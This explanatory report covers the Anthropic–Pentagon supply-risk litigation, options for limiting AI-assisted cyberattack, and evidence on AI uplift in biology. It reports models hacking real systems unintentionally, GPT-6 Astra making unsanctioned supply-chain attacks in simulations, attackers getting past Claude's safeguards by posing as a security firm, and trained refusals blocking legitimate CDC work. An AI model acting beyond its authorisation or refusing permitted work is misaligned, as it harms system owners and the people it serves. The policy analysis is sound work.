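In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term. The statute also requires the Pentagon to explain why milder measures would fail, which it had not done. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

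Lin found the government's other behaviour hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, the government had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, and it later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit majority applied a broader statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It found that the Pentagon had good grounds to conclude that Claude might not perform as needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and had refused to relax its contract terms. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They rejected the free-speech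 claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted in response to the company's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought manipulation meant deliberate subversion and deception, because the statute lists it alongside sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

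The majority's reading fits the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate", but those words could describe many software companies, since most update their products and many restrict what customers may do. Anthropic made this point on October 13, when it asked the same panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

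The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios expected the government to appeal over the other designation (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

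The section 4713 label remains in force for now. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to an April article in MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and its commercial dealings with defence contractors.

### Should the government or the supplier decide?

The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a general, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

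An incident in January 2026 added to this worry. After the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander planning the next operation might still wonder whether Anthropic would object to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

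Anthropic's best argument is that declining a sale does not give it control of the military. The company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can choose not to buy Claude if the model does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A developer also knows a good deal about where its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a job in which an error could kill people.

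Both arguments can be right as long as the government has other suppliers and a company can refuse without being ruined. If only one developer had a good enough model, or if all of them insisted on the same limits, private companies would in effect be making military policy. That was not the situation in February, when Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. It was less clear that Anthropic could refuse without being ruined. The company estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

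### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and published part of the text. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, except that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on purchased personal data.

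The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is much weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI says the contract refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. But the policy at signing was Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. The surveillance clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted, though the word "intentionally" could exempt data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

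The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's agreement for classified work also allows the government to use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly says that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. According to press reports, xAI also accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

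### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two exceptions by watching how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin's order treats these facts as undisputed. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no access to the model and cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program that produces them cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it.

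A supplier would usually learn of a violation from a leak, a partner or the press. Even then, the supplier would struggle to prove a breach of contract in court, because the government could refuse to disclose secret evidence.

The supplier can instead train the model to refuse. This works without anyone monitoring how the model is used, but the dual-use problem remains, since a request to match names with addresses could come from an agency planning mass surveillance or from one arranging an evacuation. Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

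The appeals court has now made this option legally risky too. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. Anthropic's ability to build limits into the model therefore helped the government win, even though the dispute began over a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce.

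OpenAI says it keeps more control because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and because employees with security clearances stay involved. These measures should help prevent some misuse, particularly on small drones that cannot rely on a cloud connection. But a clearance does not entitle an employee to know about every operation, and an employee who saw a violation could not lawfully make it public.

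Inspectors inside the government can see much more, but they depend on honest records. From 2006 a secret court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records on condition that it searched them only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 met that standard. The violation had lasted more than two years, and the court learned of it only because the government reported it.

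### What Congress could do

A statute would answer the government's objection to Anthropic's terms, since elected legislators would set the limits. It would also bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by changing contractors.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a narrower provision to the annual defence authorisation bill. It is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). In July the Arms Control Association reported that the Senate's armed services committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons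 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include robust guardrails, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. None of these proposals had become law by early December. The defence bill is their best chance, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. However, negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants.

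Congress can also forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use of AI. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search personal records for signs of terrorism. The programme's office closed, but National Journal reported in 2006 that parts of the work had continued under new names at the NSA. A funding ban on AI surveillance would therefore have to describe the forbidden activity, apply to every agency, and cover the secret parts of the budget.

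Reporting duties are easier to pass and leave commanders free to act. Congress already receives yearly reports on the approval of autonomous weapons. It could extend these to general-purpose models and require the Pentagon to keep records of prompts and answers for inspectors general, each department's internal watchdogs. An inspector could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov already produces. Most of the reports would have to stay secret, so the public would depend on a few committee members to object.

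Finally, Congress could change the procurement rules. It could define "manipulation" in the 2018 act as covert or deceptive conduct, as Henderson read it, and state that openly refusing a contract term is not a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still reject any supplier whose terms it disliked. To protect operations already under way, the same law could require suppliers to disclose every restriction they have trained into a model and to give several months' notice before withdrawing the model.

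## What could limits on AI-assisted cyberattack look like?

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software, and AI models have become very good at finding them. A limit on AI-assisted cyberattack therefore has to keep models from helping with break-ins while letting defenders use them to repair their own systems. Developers try to do this by blocking some requests and giving trusted defenders the strongest models first. Governments tried to make a similar distinction in export rules for hacking tools, and the United States took eight years to reach a workable version.

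### What the tests of 2026 found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. Taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises in single skills, which no model could complete before April 2025. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts a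 month later. The newer version also took over a second network that the earlier one had failed to take over.

The Last Ones was an easy target, with weak defences and a route its designers left open on purpose. AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no such route. Two OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

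| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could stay hidden in a real company's network. It does show what someone might be able to do after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards.

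The models' low cost matters as much as their skill. At $168 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. A criminal group could afford that, but few groups could hire enough experts to attack 1,000 networks by hand. Models are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

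### What attackers have done with models

Real attackers have used less inventive methods than the tests did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

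Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use automated tools written for authorised security testing, and run them on cheap open models or on models they access through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

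Some break-ins had no human attacker. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The problem may be growing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made these unauthorized attacks more often than two of its predecessors. A law that punishes people for intending to break in would not cover these cases, so legislators would need to separately require whoever runs such a test to contain it.

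### Where a rule could draw the line

An attack on software usually has four steps. Someone finds a flaw, proves it is real, builds an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to gain control), and runs the exploit against a target without permission. Defenders also take the first three steps, and professional testers run exploits with the owner's consent.

| Step | Why defenders need it | What defenders would lose under a ban |
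|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | To repair it before an attacker finds it | The chance to repair flaws that attackers find with other models |
| Prove it | To convince the software's maker | A quick way to tell real reports from false ones |
| Build an exploit | To check whether defences would stop an intruder | Realistic tests, or the time to write exploits by hand |
| Run it on a live system | To test the system for its owner | Nothing, if the ban covers only use without permission |

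Banning the first step, finding flaws, would do the most damage, because a model has to find the flaws in insecure code to help programmers repair it. A ban on proving that a flaw is real would waste the time of the people who do the repairs. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving too many worthless ones, many of them written with AI.

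A restriction is easier to justify at the third step, producing a dependable exploit. Millions of programmers need to find and repair flaws, but few people outside security firms and research groups need a dependable exploit. The boundary is blurred because a convincing proof that a flaw exists is sometimes already a working exploit. A provider can tolerate this ambiguity if it blocks doubtful requests only from customers it has not checked.

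At the fourth step, the limit depends on whether the system's owner has given permission, as in computer-crime law, and a provider can ask for evidence. Companies that issue security certificates for websites make applicants prove that they control the site, for example by placing a particular file on it. A provider could demand similar proof before letting a model attack a live system from the provider's own computers. An outside tester could provide a signed contract instead. This check would fail if the customer copied the exploit and ran it somewhere else, so it cannot replace restrictions on building exploits.

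### The control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then control exports under their own laws. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

The 2013 text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, since a traveller with an infected phone might then have broken the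 law by crossing a border.

That wording also described ordinary security work. To prove that a serious flaw exists, a researcher often has to defeat a protective measure and make a program run instructions supplied from outside. An explanation of how to do this could count as controlled technology.

The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 made the problem worse. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would usually have rejected applications involving exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received almost 300 comments on the draft. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Attackers would not have applied for licences, but a researcher might have had to apply for one before explaining a flaw to a foreign software company, or to a foreign colleague in the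 same office.

The department abandoned the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also replaced the word "operation" with the narrower "command and control", and excluded ordinary software updates. Commerce issued a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. Companies can now send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, though stricter conditions apply to government customers in certain countries. This licence exemption does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation.

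Negotiators first based the controls on what the software does, but ended up basing them on who receives it and whether the system's owner agrees. An AI law covering any model that can generate intrusion software would repeat the original mistake, because nearly every good coding model can do that. The current text probably does not cover general-purpose models, because they are not specially designed to generate intrusion software. A developer that fine-tunes a model for penetration testing would have more trouble making that argument.

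Licensing gave governments some power over companies that sold spyware. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked files showed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. But licensing also lets a government approve harmful sales. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists but isn't a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

### Blocking requests by default

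Developers already restrict the later steps of an attack and relax the limits for customers they have checked. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it at first limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A law could make this practice mandatory by requiring providers to block requests from unverified customers to build working exploits or attack live systems. Anyone could still use a model to find and repair flaws.

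Regulators would need to test whether the blocks work rather than rely on a developer's written policy. AISI's test with the safeguards off measures what a model can do. Repeating it with the safeguards on would measure how much of that ability an ordinary customer can use. The testers would also have to try to get around the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

Even when blocking works, it can interfere with legitimate use, as Anthropic found when its repair to Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. The NCSC's finding about illegal resellers suggests that some attackers will use other people's accounts, which a better filter alone cannot prevent.

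### Does a head start for defenders work?

A head start means giving defenders a model some months before attackers can get a similar one. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, whose partners found thousands of serious flaws. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

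Finding a software flaw protects users only after the software's maker has written a repair, called a patch, and they have installed it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, while mass attacks on such flaws appeared after a median of five days. Other flaws probably take longer to patch, because defenders have less reason to hurry.

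If the number of unpatched systems halves every 55 days, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is roughly:

Share exposed = 0.5 ^ ((head start − time to write the patch) ÷ 55), with times in days

With a head start of 180 days and 60 days to write the patch, users have 120 days to install it, and about 22 percent of systems remain exposed. Writing the patch in 10 days reduces the exposed share to 12 percent. Halving the time users take to install it instead, from 55 days to 27.5, reduces the share to 5 percent. With a head start of only 90 days and the original delays, 69 percent remain exposed. The formula is too optimistic over long periods, because it leaves 1 percent of systems exposed after a year, while Verizon found about 8 percent of flaws still open.

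The formula also assumes that attackers learn about the flaw only when they get a similar model. In practice, publishing a patch alerts them, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI will probably shorten the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack. The NCSC now advises organisations to install patches within hours and put fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

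How long a head start lasts depends on the best alternative model available to attackers. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability between leading models and open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It has since found a narrower gap, so a programme that counts on a six-month head start may get less.

The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but incomplete. Software makers issued patches at record rates from June to late September, and by then nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with the head start having worked, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new models. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. A head start does little to prevent such attacks on, for example, a hospital with no staff to install updates.

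Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could lose access to patient records. Funding for staff, testing and replacement equipment may therefore protect more people than another month of early access to a model.

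### The American clearinghouse

With thousands of new reports, several organisations may also find the same flaw while nobody works on a more dangerous one. The June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check which are real, decide which need repair first, and help distribute patches. A separate clause directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

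A shared list would spare software makers duplicate reports and let officials direct help to programs that many hospitals or power companies use. But anyone who stole the list would learn about many unrepaired flaws at once. The order contains no rules on how to protect the list or on whether the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, may use a flaw before the software maker repairs it.

That omission matters because American companies have little reason to join the clearinghouse if they suspect that it passes their reports to government hackers, as happens in China. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking operations. Congress could forbid agencies to use the American clearinghouse's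 reports for attacks and set a deadline for telling the software's maker.

### Withholding a dangerous finding

Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. That period is too short for a weakness in encryption, because the same mathematics protects products made by thousands of companies, and replacing it takes years.

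On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, rather than in several years.

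In July, Anthropic published its Mythos attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The two cases suggest a reasonable rule under which researchers publish results about methods nobody relies on but delay details when real systems are at risk.

Secrecy gives defenders time to switch but doesn't stop other laboratories from making the same discovery, and they now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Outsiders also have to guess what the problem is. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older families. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate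 threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve.

A head start also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied, because new encryption standards protect only what people send after adopting them. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later.

Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder honest cryptographers, who learn to trust a method by trying to break it. The companies give the same reason for their own testing, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument applies equally to university cryptographers, who would need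 a way to get approved access.

Here the companies chose to report what they found. A law could require such reports, with a time limit on secrecy and a review by independent cryptographers. The reports should go to an agency responsible for defence, since an agency that reads foreign communications may prefer to keep a weakness secret. In this case the NSA put its defensive role first and urged the owners of sensitive networks to replace the affected systems.

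### Cyber operations by states

None of these limits would restrain governments much, because developers can exempt military customers, as Anthropic did for offensive cyber operations, and a large state can build its own models.

In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under them, states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure, should try to stop the spread of malicious tools, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. The norms do not forbid espionage, which accounts for much of what states do in other countries' networks.

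Governments seldom restrict their own hackers because they gain a lot from hacking and cannot check whether rivals have stopped. Satellites can photograph missiles but not exploits, which are computer files. A government can also use the same access to a foreign network to collect intelligence today and to cause damage in a war. Even the American process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying leaves the choice to officials from the agencies concerned. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it.

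Governments have been more willing to limit what they buy. In 2023 President Biden barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the trade in hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed its voluntary code of practice, which covers export controls, government purchases and oversight of how agencies use the tools. The code still leaves governments free to buy and use the tools. It may also matter less as models improve, because an agency that can write exploits with AI needs spyware companies less.

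Narrow agreements between rivals are possible but hard to assess. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security firm FireEye later counted far fewer break-ins by China-based groups, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said China was no longer keeping to it.

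## What could limits on dangerous biology look like?

A cyberattack can begin as soon as someone has working code, but making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory work. Governments can therefore control these physical steps as well as the models. How strict the limits on models should be depends on how much the models help someone make a weapon. So far, experiments have found that models help much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory.

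### Two kinds of system

General models such as Claude and GPT explain published science, plan experiments and help people work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that analyse and design molecules such as proteins. A researcher might give one a protein sequence and ask what a change would do, or describe a task and ask for a new protein that performs it. Vaccine and drug developers use both kinds of model.

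A general model could help a beginner reproduce a known danger, while a design tool is more useful to an expert who wants to make something new. The two kinds of model also need different safeguards. People write to a general model in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and can search conversations for signs of harmful intent. Chan and colleagues explain that refusal training transfers poorly to design tools, which mostly receive sequences and structures that reveal nothing about the user's intent. The developer of a design tool therefore has to control who uses it or screen what it produces.

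Many of these tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 advanced tools closely, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The newest tools may be easier to control. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly rely on proprietary data and unpublished methods, so fewer outsiders can copy their work.

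AI tools have designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has reported a new human pathogen that AI designed and researchers then made and tested.

General models working as agents can now run some biological design tools by themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Someone who could not operate such a tool may be able to have a general model do it. Safeguards on general models therefore have to cover the tools the models use as well as the answers they write.

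### Novices at a computer

To measure uplift, researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming tasks under one condition each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

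Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had used only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6 percent of whom reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

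The multiple sounds more alarming than the actual scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The written tests also relied on only ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial found much less uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet with or without leading models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial tested what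 the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

| Result | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. For the three core tasks together, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent rate.

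Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models got further on average, and 21 of the 22 steps tracked had a higher completion rate among them than among participants without models. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

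Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with models found them less helpful as the weeks passed.

The conditions differed from a real attacker's in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be far more determined than a student volunteer.

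A developer's trial in November 2026 adds little evidence. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gave novices five hours to write a laboratory plan using either its own Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also does not show how much either one helps beyond an internet search.

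### Are laboratory skills still the main barrier?

Sceptics argue that making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives this argument some support. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its biological attacks failed, and it turned to chemical weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues seemed to confirm the sceptics' view, since participants with excellent written advice still failed in the laboratory.

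In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, re-examined why the novices had failed. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), studied one task in which participants had to choose materials from a list before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about four in five of them had failed for lack of practical skill.

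Laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 people requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method, and the 12 successes were 41 percent of that group, compared with 21 percent of all 56. The models had often given bad advice about which materials to use, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that trials with newer models could show more uplift.

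Their analysis weakens the sceptical case but doesn't overturn it, because most of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. Those 29 may also have been the most able, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41 percent figure suggests.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills, so lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence. If they are right, governments should focus more on who can get the materials.

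Trained scientists are also a concern. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Trained scientists already have many of the skills that the novices lacked, and nobody has run a laboratory trial of comparable size with experts.

### Why developers added safeguards anyway

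Developers have mostly acted without proof of a danger, because they could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic is not certain that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1 but treats it as if it does. It concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, but restricted the model's help with dual-use research as a precaution.

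The evidence behind that decision is mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which meant that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Its answers contained errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and were too optimistic until someone challenged them. People with less expertise tended to miss these mistakes.

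In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked in teams with language-model experts to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease and three did not. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. The exercise was small and tested only planning, but it suggests that models can help a trained biologist move into an unfamiliar field.

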